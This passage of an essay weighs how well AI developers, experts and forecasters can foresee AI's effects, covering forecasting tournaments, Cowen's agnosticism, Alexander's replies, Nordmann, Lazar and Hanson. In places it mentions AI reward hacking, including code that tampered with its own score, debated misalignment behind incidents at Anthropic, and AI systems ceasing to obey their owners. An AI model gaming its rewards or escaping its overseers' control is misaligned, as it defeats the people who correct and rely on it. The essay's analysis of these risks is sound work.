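Forecasting tournaments offer a more systematic comparison. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 specialists and 89 "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting many kinds of events, for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the scores for the 38 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025.

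The specialists did better on AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils.

| AI result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
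| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The specialists rated these outcomes about two and a half times as likely as the superforecasters did. Even so, the specialists gave each outcome less than a 50% chance, and the Olympiad result less than 10%.

The specialists' lead also disappears when all 38 questions are counted. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap small enough to be due to chance. One reason is that the specialists also expected fast progress in climate technology, which did not happen. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The specialists forecast that machines would remove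 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air a year, and the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million.

In both fields, the specialists expected more progress than the generalists. They may have known something about AI that the generalists did not, or they may have been optimists in a field where optimism turned out to be right. Four results are too few to show which explanation is right, especially since three of them depended on much the same improvement in language models.

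Knowledge and skill mattered, since a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But neither individual specialists nor individual superforecasters beat a formula that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than the difference between specialists and superforecasters. An outsider who needs a forecast therefore gains more from combining many forecasts than from finding the right kind of expert.

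According to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*, the specialists put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with views on the long-term ones, so it doesn't help in deciding whom to believe about the largest risks.

The tournament tested creators only indirectly, because its specialists knew a subject but had not necessarily built anything. The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, is a slightly more direct test. Its 339 experts come from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy, and they answer questions roughly once a month (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Their repeated answers should eventually show whether people in the industry foresee changes before economists do.

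Forecasters also have reputations to protect. In the panel's fifth round, published in February 2026, superforecasters were asked when AI would match them at forecasting. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the institute's summary had made the superforecasters sound too bullish about AI.

### What people will do with it

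After a technology is released, its effects depend on people its creators have never met. The philosopher Don Ihde (1999), in *Technology and Prognostic Predicaments*, coined the term "designer fallacy" for the belief that a designer's intentions determine a technology's uses and effects. He took the idea from literary criticism, where the "intentional fallacy" is the belief that a poem means only what the poet meant. A shoemaker's hammer is for driving nails, but its design doesn't stop anyone from using it as a paperweight or a murder weapon.

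Ihde writes that inventors first designed the typewriter to help people with poor sight, and the telephone as a sort of hearing aid. Offices soon adopted both, and the original uses became marginal. Ihde calls technologies "multistable", meaning that the same device can be used differently in different surroundings. He also thinks the possibilities are limited. Optical instruments led to both the telescope and the microscope, but they could not by themselves lead to radio astronomy.

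Creators have also been wrong about the effects of their own technologies. In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the atomic bomb, predicted "energy too cheap to meter by 1980". Few people understood nuclear physics better, but the price of electricity also depends on builders, lenders, regulators and voters, and his knowledge of physics did not help him predict what they would do.

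Nobody had more practical experience of early X-ray machines than radiologists. They saw the skin burns early and knew that lead blocked the rays, yet they were slow to put up shields. Doctors adopted X-rays very soon after their discovery, sometimes exposed patients for as long as 70 minutes, and even used them to treat acne. By 1911 there were documented burns, cancers and deaths. At a meeting of radiologists in 1920, almost everyone at the table had lost a hand and could not cut the chicken they were served.

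Outsiders do not necessarily predict any better. Ihde recalls that another philosopher, Isaac Levi, assured him that ultrasound scans were bound to be harmless. A few months later, Ihde sent Levi a report of a Japanese study suggesting that frequent scans affected the nervous systems of fetuses. The RAND Corporation hired the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to find out why early AI was falling short of its builders' promises. Some later designers found his criticism useful, but by Ihde's account, his argument also implied that nobody could build the kind of chess computer that IBM later built.

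But outsiders do know their own lives and institutions. Ihde admires the Amish, a religious community that avoids most modern technology, for considering whether each new device would support or erode their values. They accepted roller blades, which they saw as much the same as a child's scooter, and still refuse electricity and television. A roller blade engineer could not make that judgement for them, because it depends on knowing Amish life rather than engineering. Similarly, a teacher knows better than a software company how pupils will try to cheat.

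LeCun now gives similar advice about jobs. In an interview reported by Fortune (2026), he said "Don't listen to CEOs" and told people to listen to economists instead. This is consistent with his earlier position if builders are the authorities on the machine and economists are the authorities on the labour market. But it abandons the idea that outsiders should leave a technology's effects to the people who build it.

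Creators are sometimes the first to see how people use their technology. Amodei has written that Anthropic detected and blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons. No economist or teacher could have noticed those attempts. A company that runs its product on its own computers, unlike the maker of a hammer, can watch how customers use it. But records of use cover only what people have already tried, so a company can't tell from them how a school or a labour market will change in response.

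Social scientists may be able to learn some of a technology's effects in advance. The New World's *Predicting the traffic jam, not the automobile* describes a proposal by Iyad Rahwan and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development to put volunteers in simulations of technologies that do not exist yet, and observe what they do and which trade-offs they accept. The method is best suited to near-future technologies such as self-driving cars. Volunteers who know that the simulation will end may also behave differently than they would if everyone around them had the real technology. Running such studies takes training in human behaviour, which most engineers lack.

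### What creators gain from their reports

Even when creators know the most, they have reasons to slant what they tell other people. A company that plays down a danger may avoid regulation and keep its customers, but talk of dangerously powerful AI can also attract investors, as critics of hype point out. LeCun complained in 2026 that chief executives have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell". Three years earlier, he had told TIME that working at Meta coloured his own opinion "to some extent". Outsiders therefore can't correct for the bias by always assuming that the danger is greater than a company says, or always assuming that it is smaller.

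One way to judge a company's sincerity is to look for statements and actions that go against its own interests. In October 2026 the critic Nathan Calvin listed things Anthropic had done in its own interest, including a letter telling Congress that the break-ins were best understood as the result of a setup error and not as evidence of misaligned goals, a position the company later retreated from. Amodei conceded that some items were mistakes and answered with a list of expensive safety measures, such as strict filters against biological misuse and support for a California law on AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that the measures were expensive but suspects that other considerations forced the company to take several of them. Acts against a company's own interests are better evidence of its motives than press releases, but a sincere company can still be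 wrong about its models.

Anthropic's public report in August stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa writes that the private version gave a central estimate of just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public sentence fairly summarized the central estimate but left out the uncertainty, which outsiders would have wanted to know about when deciding how soon to prepare.

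METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, so METR could not pass it on. The company explained that the details could help other developers go faster. Concern about a race is a respectable reason to withhold them, but a company would also want to do so for purely commercial reasons, so the explanation doesn't show which motive was stronger.

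Some critics think evaluators like METR are too close to the companies to be a real check. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points to METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic can also withdraw any power METR has over it. These are serious weaknesses, but METR's later reports were still critical of Anthropic. Its October review called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and Anthropic, which had the right to veto the review, published no objection and made no redactions.

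Amodei has promised evaluators ongoing access like employees have, and compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. But the law gives bank supervisors their access. A legislature could give AI evaluators similar rights without limiting what any company builds, and outsiders would then depend less on creators' willingness to share what they know.

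## If nobody can foresee the effects, should everyone wait?

Creators know how a technology works and often what its next version will do, but nobody has a good record of foreseeing its effects on society. Some people conclude that outsiders should stop trying. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, made this case about AI in March 2023 on his blog, Marginal Revolution. The Free Press, an online newspaper, later reprinted the essay as *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (Cowen, 2023).

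### Cowen's case for taking the plunge

Cowen argues that nobody at the beginning of printing or the fossil fuel era had any real idea of the changes that would follow. Printing helped bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions. In Cowen's telling, it also contributed to the wars of religion and spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. He grants that people can imperfectly predict the short-term effects of such a technology, but he thinks nobody, including the heads of AI companies, is any good at predicting what comes after that.

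Cowen then argues that the longer people reason about the future from scratch, the more pessimistic they become, because it is easier to describe destruction than to describe how the many parts of a working society would fit together. They also start to feel that they can see what is coming, which he calls "an illusion of predictability". He recommends "radical agnosticism" instead, which treats every specific scenario as unlikely and human extinction from AI as one distant possibility among many.

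Cowen imagines a critic asking whether he would board a plane if he had no idea whether it could land. He answers that staying on the ground is not an option. Most living Americans have known only a period in which their country dominated the world and technology changed little, and he thinks that period is ending whatever anyone decides about AI. He concludes that "we should take the plunge," because if upheaval is coming anyway, people may as well get something for it, such as cheap intelligence and an American lead over China.

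Most of the argument depends on this last step, where Cowen predicts that the good effects will "considerably outweigh the bad", that AI can help with other threats to humanity's survival, and that it may prolong American dominance. But he also thinks nobody can foresee even the medium term, which leaves him no basis for these predictions. The historical examples have a similar weakness. We know printing and fire were worth having because we know how they turned out, but if an invention had gone badly enough, nobody would be left to write its history.

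Cowen doesn't object to all early work. He supports research on making AI systems do what people intend, and has funded some of it.

### What Popper and Hayek thought people could predict

Cowen writes, without elaborating, that "your inner Hayekian (Popperian?)" should eventually pull you away from worries about extinction. The philosopher Karl Popper and the economist Friedrich Hayek both argued that a society's future is largely unpredictable, but their arguments support less than Cowen wants.

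Popper argued in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history. Nobody can predict scientifically how knowledge will grow, he said, since anyone who knew today what people will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. He concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history, at least so far as it depends on new knowledge.

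Popper said that this does not rule out other social predictions. An economist can still predict what will happen under stated conditions. Elsewhere in the book, he contrasts forecasting a typhoon with working out how to build a shelter that would withstand one. The builder's knowledge is useful even when nobody can say when the next typhoon will come. Popper also preferred small reforms to large ones, because people can see what a small reform has done and correct it. That preference doesn't clearly support rushing ahead with AI, since putting it into every school and office at once would be a very large experiment, as would a worldwide ban.

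Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that nobody can gather all the knowledge a society uses, because it is scattered among millions of people who each know their own circumstances. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why it is scarce. In his 1974 Nobel lecture, he argued that economists can predict general patterns but seldom particular events. He wanted policy makers to act like gardeners, who provide the conditions for growth, rather than like craftsmen shaping an object.

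This is a strong objection to a ministry that tries to list which jobs will exist in twenty years. But much of the scattered knowledge Hayek describes belongs to outsiders, such as a hospital manager who knows which of his systems would fail first. Outsiders use that knowledge when they prepare for their own circumstances, and Hayek's argument doesn't imply that they should wait. It also counts against leaving a technology's creators to prepare for its effects alone, since they can't gather the knowledge any better than a ministry can.

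### The safe uncertainty fallacy

The writer Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, published on Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to conclude that a situation will be fine because nobody can predict anything about it. Alexander couldn't tell what a stronger version of Cowen's argument would be, so he tried three. He tested them by imagining that astronomers had spotted an alien starship a hundred miles long, heading for Earth.

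One reading is about base rates, meaning how often something has happened in similar cases: hardly anything has ever threatened to kill everybody, so without strong evidence we should assume that AI won't. Nobody has a base rate for starships, though, and for AI, people can choose the comparison that gives the answer they want. None of the hundred or so major inventions before AI has wiped out humanity. But if AI counts as a more intelligent successor species, Alexander says, there have been about a dozen since the australopithecines, and each wiped out the one before. His prehistory is crude, but it is enough to show that choosing a comparison requires an argument, which Cowen hadn't given.

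Another reading is that so many things could happen that any one of them is improbable. The aliens might be scientists or missionaries, they might want to buy uranium, or they might have died long ago. But counting the possibilities doesn't tell us how probable each one is, because they are neither equally likely nor equally specific. If killing everyone were 1% likely just because it was one possibility in a hundred, anyone could halve the danger by inventing another hundred harmless stories, which is absurd.

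The last reading is that without proof of a danger, people should treat its probability as zero. Alexander compares this to early 2020, when doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people. Nobody had studied the question yet, so there was also no evidence against it spreading that way.

All three replies seem right to me­thodical readers of probability, but Alexander's own rule for ignorance is shakier.

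He says that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. By that rule, a person who knows nothing about the starship should give a 50% chance that it carries missionaries, 50% that it carries traders and 50% that it carries scientists. These add up to 150%, but the total can't exceed 100%. His own estimate that AI has a 33% chance of causing human extinction must therefore rest on particular reasons, and readers have to judge it by those reasons.

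He is also a little unfair to Cowen, who expects many bad disruptions and never quite says that things will be fine. Cowen says that things will be disrupted anyway. The starship example doesn't address this, because nobody on Earth decided to build the starship.

### What ignorance does to the case for acting

Not knowing what a technology will do isn't evidence that it is safe, but it weakens the case for any specific measure. If an alien starship were approaching Earth, firing missiles at it might save everyone, or it might provoke visitors who only wanted uranium. Without some idea of who is on board, nobody can tell which is more likely. Pointing more telescopes at the ship requires much less knowledge, and might reveal something about the visitors.

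Ignorance about a technology's effects therefore weakens the case for restricting it the most, and the case for trying to anticipate those effects the least. Cowen would object that more argument only makes people more confident. That is a fair objection to long chains of reasoning that nobody can check, but it doesn't apply to testing a model or counting how many firms have stopped hiring.

People can also judge a particular design without foreseeing the technology's long-term effects. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Response to Tyler Cowen’s Existential risk, AI* points out that engineers can say a certain nuclear plant might melt down even if they don't know what nuclear power will do to civilisation.

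Cowen's later remarks rely less on the claim that nobody can foresee the effects. In the interview he announced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), he argued that people worried about AI needed to make a more convincing case and were too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over an uncertain risk. He has also complained that about twenty years of discussion had produced no formal model of the danger. Critics named several models of when powerful AI might arrive and how fast it might then improve, but these describe AI's progress more than the chance of disaster. In an interview with the magazine The Point, quoted in The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*, he said he had "never been convinced" that AI would destroy the world.

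Asking for a better case is reasonable, but it doesn't fit well with radical agnosticism. If a good model would persuade him, then people can learn something about the future in advance. His complaint about freedom is about restriction. He later signed the 2026 statement *We Must Act Now*, which suggests that he sees no conflict between being agnostic and preparing.

### Nordmann's "if and then"

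The philosopher Alfred Nordmann worries about people who say they are only supposing something about the future, then talk as if they knew it. He raised this in the 2000s, during a debate over nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at close to the scale of atoms. Enthusiasts hoped it would extend lives and make minds more powerful, and ethicists had begun to discuss whether that would be good.

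Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, describes a recurring kind of sentence in this debate, which starts with a technology that might be possible and ends with a consequence that needs attention now, dropping the "if" along the way. For example, he accepts that if people could ever cure ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the cure amounted to murder. But some campaigners shorten this to the claim that anyone who questions the research today is complicit in murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed.

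Graphs of past progress can also make a possibility look like a prediction. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed patients spell out words through electrodes in the brain. Patients could send 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 a few years later. According to the minutes, if progress continued at a similar rate, patients might communicate at about the speed of natural speech by 2020. The minutes didn't claim that progress would continue at that rate, but they included no reason to expect it.

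Nordmann objects partly because ethical concern is scarce, and time spent on immortality leaves less for questions such as whether nanoparticles are poisonous. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi don't settle this, because they tested members of the public, not ethicists. Nordmann also objects that new technologies change people's values along with their lives, so if we judge a distant future by our own values, we are telling its inhabitants what is good for them.

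Nordmann holds up the response to global warming as the better model. People first confirmed that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it, and nobody called for an ethics of life under water. The example is awkward because Nordmann himself doubts that they were doing enough. Gathering evidence first works well only when the response doesn't take too long to prepare.

It is harder to tell which futures are incredible. Nordmann criticized, for example, a passage in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that it was important to consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann thought Bostrom was inferring "we must take it seriously" from "we can't rule it out", and he was right that this inference is weak. But few people in 2026 would call the possibility incredible, and anyone who had used Nordmann's test in 2007 to decide what to study would have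 left out intelligent machines.

Nordmann isn't against preparing, as he makes clear in a later paper, *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*. Firefighters train for a plane crashing into a nuclear power station, and pilots practise for engine failure in a thunderstorm. They don't need forecasts to do this, because they know that such accidents can happen in the world as it is. He thinks that focusing on the future can make people miss what is in front of them. Fracking, for example, was an old idea, but it surprised energy experts who had assumed that the latest science would decide where energy came from.

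Like Price's checklists, this kind of training works less well for new kinds of risk. Nordmann does allow thought experiments about such risks, as long as everyone remembers that they are imaginary. The philosopher Armin Grunwald takes a similar middle position: he accepts speculation about future technologies if those speculating make clear what sort of knowledge it rests on, but he would not call it applied ethics.

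### The technological horizon

In his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Seth Lazar proposes that people make conditional claims, and only about what lies within a "technological horizon", rather than try to predict how the world will go overall.

He means the possible worlds that people can reasonably understand from what they already know about AI and present society. If the AI system is purely imaginary, nothing constrains speculation about it, and nobody can influence it except by stopping research altogether. If the society is imaginary too, the forecaster has to invent a whole world before asking what AI would do to it. Lazar therefore asks what hazards and opportunities would arise if plausible extensions of today's systems arrived in today's institutions.

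Lazar's main example is the AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks without supervision. When he wrote in April 2025, it was unclear whether agents would stall for years because they were too unreliable, match a competent person at a computer, or go far beyond that. He didn't need to predict which would happen to conclude that capable agents would tend to give more power to the few platform companies that already hold a great deal of it over their users. Other forces might outweigh this tendency.

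A claim of this kind answers most of Nordmann's complaint, because its "if" half describes a system similar to one that people can already test. Popper allowed social predictions of this kind, and Cowen has little reason to object, since he accepts imperfect short-term forecasts.

Lazar's method works less well for what he calls transformative AI, which would rapidly change nearly every part of society and have abilities that are hard to anticipate in detail. He compares forecasting its effects to predicting what someone would do with infinite wishes from a genie. He admits that looking beyond the horizon is probably a bad strategy in general, but he suspects that transformative AI lies within the horizon. He saw a real chance that it would arrive within ten years, built by the companies that make AI now, on designs related to current ones, in a society much like ours.

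That may be true on the day the technology arrives, but a technology that changes nearly everything soon removes the familiar institutions that made the forecast possible. Lazar partly allows for this. He would rather people work out how such AI might move society from its present state to a new one than simply imagine society ten years afterwards. People can probably foresee the first few changes, such as what happens to courts when people can file a thousand lawsuits at no cost, but it is much harder to predict what replaces the courts.

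### How accurate have long-range forecasts been?

Cowen and Lazar both make claims about how far ahead people can see, and we can partly test those claims against past forecasts. The most famous set of forecasts comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had become the leading professional futurist, and Anthony Wiener. They listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century.

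Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts from industry and universities to each score every forecast on the list from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). About 45% of the forecasts had an average score of 2 or better, which counted as accurate. For forecasts about computers and communication, the figure was about 80%.

| Best-rated forecasts | Worst-rated forecasts |
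|---|---|
| Cheap, high-capacity communication, worldwide and local | Human hibernation for months or years |
| Widespread use of computers in business | Nuclear explosives for mining, excavation and power |
| Satellite broadcasts direct to homes | Cheap, fairly effective ground-based missile defence |
| Many uses for lasers | Human hibernation for hours or days |

Kahn and Wiener were much too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their main list of a hundred innovations. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, checked whether they could have meant something weaker. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) explains that they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, with odds that allowed probabilities of up to about 83%, so they must have considered the main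 hundred likelier than that. Their book denies trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, but Muehlhauser thinks many of its statements read most naturally as predictions.

It is harder to say whether 45% is a poor score. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 about the same 100 innovations, so we can't tell which predictions were obvious and which were bold. The judges also disagreed a good deal, especially about vague items such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

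Other studies used larger samples. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) was based on a project for the US Department of Defense that drew on 300 documents. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts, found 2,092 specific enough to assess, and checked 1,055 against later evidence.

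Only two of the nine features that Fye and colleagues examined made a statistically significant difference. Forecasts did better when they were shorter-term and when they used quantitative methods, such as extending a trend. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods gave the best estimates of when. The forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early, so readers can't correct the dates by always adding a few years.

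The long-term forecasts in that study did worse than a random guess. But Muehlhauser then commissioned a follow-up on forecasts of ten years or more. Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis Longterm Forecasts* analysed 423 of them and concluded that they beat an uninformed guess at every range, including more than 20 years. Forecasts about the economy were the least accurate.

The two results may conflict because it is unclear how often a random guess would be right. Someone guessing at random whether a president will still be in office next year has a 50% chance of being right, but nobody knows the equivalent figure for a forecast of human hibernation by 2000. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, finds the comparisons with chance in both studies unconvincing.

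His review gives several other reasons why we can learn little from old forecasts. Many are too vague to score, such as one from 1964 that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Few forecasters said how confident they were, and hardly any expected someone to check their forecasts later. Even a precise forecast can be hard to score. The checkers of a 1967 forecast about how many Americans would be 14 or older in 2000 found two sources that disagreed, one of which counted only people 15 and over.

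Better evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked political experts precise questions about events up to 25 years ahead. But when he published his main results in 2005, very few of the ten-year forecasts could be checked yet. Accuracy fell towards chance at about three to five years, though by less than Muehlhauser had assumed from how people quote the finding.

Studies that found forecasts to be more accurate have similar problems. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) found that forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 had "respectably high" accuracy, but Muehlhauser lists it among the studies with the weaknesses he describes. Accuracy also varies among individual futurists. Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, credits the software engineer Steve Yegge with 50% accuracy and found most of Alvin Toffler's predictions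 too vague to score. When Toffler was clear, he often picked out trends that were about to stop.

Cowen's claim that nobody can see past the short term is too strong for some technologies. Kahn and Wiener predicted much of the computer age more than thirty years ahead. But they were about as confident in their predictions about nuclear mining, and a reader in 1967 had no sure way to tell which forecasts would prove right.

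### Forecasting the device and forecasting its effects

Most of these studies measure whether a device arrived, but most outsiders need to know its effects. The National Academies define technology forecasting as predicting the invention, timing, performance or spread of a machine, material or process. A forecaster can get all of that right without predicting any effect on marriage, crime or wages. "Pervasive business use of computers" was one of the best predictions on Kahn and Wiener's list, but a typist couldn't have learned from it what would happen to her job.

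*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) is the most direct comparison of predictions about technology with predictions about its effects. It checked predictions that Americans made over those fifty years and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions about effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Knowing a particular field didn't make predictions more accurate, and predicting that things would stay the same was no more reliable than predicting change.

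Effects are hard to foresee partly because they depend on what people want. Looking back at Kahn and Wiener's list, Kay (1998) observed in *The future is not what it used to be* that automated grocery stores had become technically feasible "but we don't want them". He also thought that anyone in 1966 who projected past progress forward would have greatly overestimated the change in transport, medicines and ways of life, and underestimated it only in electronics.

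Wise's result supports Cowen on what technologies do to societies, which is mainly what he is talking about. It is less damaging to conditional claims. A prediction that offices will need fewer typists if computers become cheap doesn't depend on knowing when they will become cheap, although Wise's finding suggests that people get that part wrong fairly often too.

### Experiments on technologies that do not exist yet

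Social scientists might improve on this record with the simulations of future technologies described earlier. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, Nature, 2025) proposes assigning volunteers to different versions of an imagined technology, or of the rules governing it, and comparing the results.

Their own work on driverless cars is the main example. From 2016 they asked people what a car should do when it can't avoid a crash and must put somebody at risk. As citizens, people wanted cars that saved as many lives as possible, but as customers they wanted cars that protected the passengers. A government that required the first kind might therefore find that nobody bought it. A later online version, the Moral Machine, collected more than 40 million decisions from around the world.

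Other researchers had people and machines play repeated games in which each side could cooperate or take advantage of the other. People cooperated less with cooperative machines than with other people, because they thought it acceptable to exploit a machine. These studies began about a decade before AI agents came into common use.

The simulations range from a written description to a full-scale habitat for a pretend Mars mission. Others fall in between, such as mock phone apps, virtual reality and "Wizard of Oz" experiments, in which a hidden person plays the part of a machine that nobody can build yet. In one such experiment, a robot boss blinked and moved its neck automatically while the experimenters chose its answers.

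Rahwan and colleagues acknowledge three things that could go wrong. Volunteers may not behave as real users would. The technology may turn out differently than expected. About twenty years ago, for example, surveys asked people how they felt about using nanotechnology to improve their minds, which is the sort of question Nordmann objected to. Society may also change in the meantime, as when the pandemic made people more willing to accept robots as carers.

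Rahwan and colleagues therefore suggest studying technologies that have at least a small working prototype, effects that show up quickly, and changes of moderate size. For AI, that means testing narrower uses, such as medical triage by machine, rather than the most ambitious scenarios. These limits are sensible, but they exclude much of what outsiders most want to know. They open their paper by imagining that scientists had foreseen what social media would do to mental health and democracy. A laboratory experiment could perhaps have detected people comparing themselves unfavourably with others, but it could hardly have shown what happens to a country's politics after ten years with most of its voters online.

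So far, there is more evidence that the method influences policy than that it predicts accurately. The driverless car studies informed policy recommendations and some legislation, but that doesn't show that people will behave as the volunteers did. Driverless taxis were operating in San Francisco by 2024, so researchers can begin to check how passengers react to them. They can't test the prediction about what customers will buy until somebody sells a fully driverless car.

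## Is work done before the design is known wasted?

Someone who correctly foresees that a technology will cause harm may still not know how to prevent it, because nobody has designed the technology yet. Safety rules for an unknown machine are likely to deal with the wrong parts. People who argue this way can agree that the danger is real but think that work on it should start once there is a design.

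### Jet engines in 1930

Yann LeCun's comparison of AI with jet engines is also an argument about timing. At a press event in Paris, he said that worrying about the safety of human-level AI was like asking in 1930, before turbojets had been invented, how to make one safe (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). Engineers later made turbojets extremely reliable. He told TIME that this took decades of fine-tuning, and that the equivalent work on superintelligent AI had not begun because nobody had a good design for it.

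This is right about much of the engineering. Nobody could have chosen the metal for a turbine blade without knowing how hot the engine would run. But 1930 doesn't fit the argument well, because the British engineer Frank Whittle applied for a patent on a turbojet that January and first ran one in 1937, so there was a design to study for seven years before there was an engine. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, LeCun later said that human-level AI could be five to ten years away. That would put AI roughly where the jet engine was in the early 1930s.

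LeCun also has a safety proposal for machines that do not exist yet. He would hard-wire their objectives so that they cannot produce outputs that break certain guardrails, and he compares choosing the guardrails to writing laws for people. If he is right, people can choose the guardrails before anyone builds the machines, and legislators may be better at choosing them than engineers.

TIME's editors added a note that the trial and error behind safe air travel killed thousands of passengers. Engineers could learn from those crashes because each one was limited to a single aircraft and whatever it hit. LeCun thinks mistakes with AI will be limited too, but that doesn't follow from the example of the jet engine, and he chose a technology that turned out safe.

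He has also applied the comparison to law, saying, according to the technology news site Gizmodo, that regulating AI now would be like regulating jet airlines before anyone had invented them. But governments regulated flying before there were jets. Under the Air Commerce Act of 1926, the US government licensed pilots, certified aircraft and investigated accidents. None of this required a turbojet design, and it gave some officials experience investigating crashes before jets arrived.

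### Computer hackers in 1945

Scott Alexander's readers made a different comparison in 2015, after he wrote about the risks of AI. They suggested that AI risk research from that year might one day look as silly as an attempt by Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, to solve hacking in 1945. Hacking is a big problem that nobody has fully solved, but Turing might have told people to lock their punch cards in a box where German spies couldn't read them.

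The locked box would not have protected against stolen passwords or software flaws. But some work from 1945 has lasted. That year Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, wrote a classified report proving that nobody can break a cipher if its key is random, secret, as long as the message and never reused. The proof does not depend on any particular machine, so faster computers have not weakened it.

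Alexander's reply relied on a similar distinction. He wanted researchers to study problems that would affect minds of many different designs, not to write a conscience in 2015 for engineers to install in an AI in 2075.

One of these is wireheading. People with electrodes in certain parts of the brain will press a button thousands of times an hour to stimulate those parts, and neglect everything else. A machine that learns by reinforcement, which rewards good results, might likewise find a way to take the reward without doing the work. Alexander recalled hearing of a program that bred pieces of code, kept the highest scorers, and eventually produced code that tampered with the score. He didn't know how future AI would work, but he thought it would very probably use either reinforcement learning or formal mathematics to make decisions.

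He was right about reinforcement learning, which AI companies now use heavily to improve their models. Ten years later, Google DeepMind's long safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), discussed how to keep models from finding ways to game their rewards.

Another of his examples has mattered less so far. He worried that a machine which weighed outcomes mathematically could be made to obey anyone who threatened it with a large enough punishment, a version of Pascal's mugging. Today's language models do not generally choose their answers by such explicit calculations. Early work on general problems is less likely to be wasted than early work on particular machines, but the eventual design can still make a general problem unimportant.

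Alexander gave two reasons not to leave even the general problems until later. The first was that experience with weak systems can mislead. A machine that can't reach its own reward mechanism will seem well behaved until it becomes clever enough to reach it. Similarly, animals evolved no defence against heroin, because for hundreds of millions of years none of them could make it. The second was that he doubted there was much time. Philosophers had worked on Pascal's wager for 345 years without finding a general solution, and the median AI researcher in one survey expected human-level AI in 25 years.

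He was less sure of this than his examples suggest. He thought there was only about a 50% chance that useful research was possible in 2015, and about a 50% chance that people should start it then.

### Hanson's case for waiting

*Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (Hanson, 2022) makes the fullest argument for waiting. Hanson assumes that AI will develop as energy and transport did, with many competing suppliers selling systems of similar ability at similar prices. He also assumes that the systems will improve gradually, no faster than customers can make use of them, and that people will mostly deal with problems as they appear.

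In this future, AI systems slowly take over roles that people now fill, such as employer, landlord or soldier, and do harm mainly through those roles. Competition limits such harm today, since a tenant can move and an army faces other armies. Hanson expects competition to keep limiting it, because each AI system will face rival systems and people will have AI advisers.

Hanson applies the same reasoning to loss of control. If a taxi firm's scheduling system stopped sending cars to passengers, the firm would quickly notice and replace it. A system that ran a whole company or army could do more damage, but owners and governments already know how to deal with managers and generals who stop obeying, and he doesn't see why an AI system would be worse. Where a runaway machine could hurt bystanders, as a car or plane might, he thinks liability insurance is enough.

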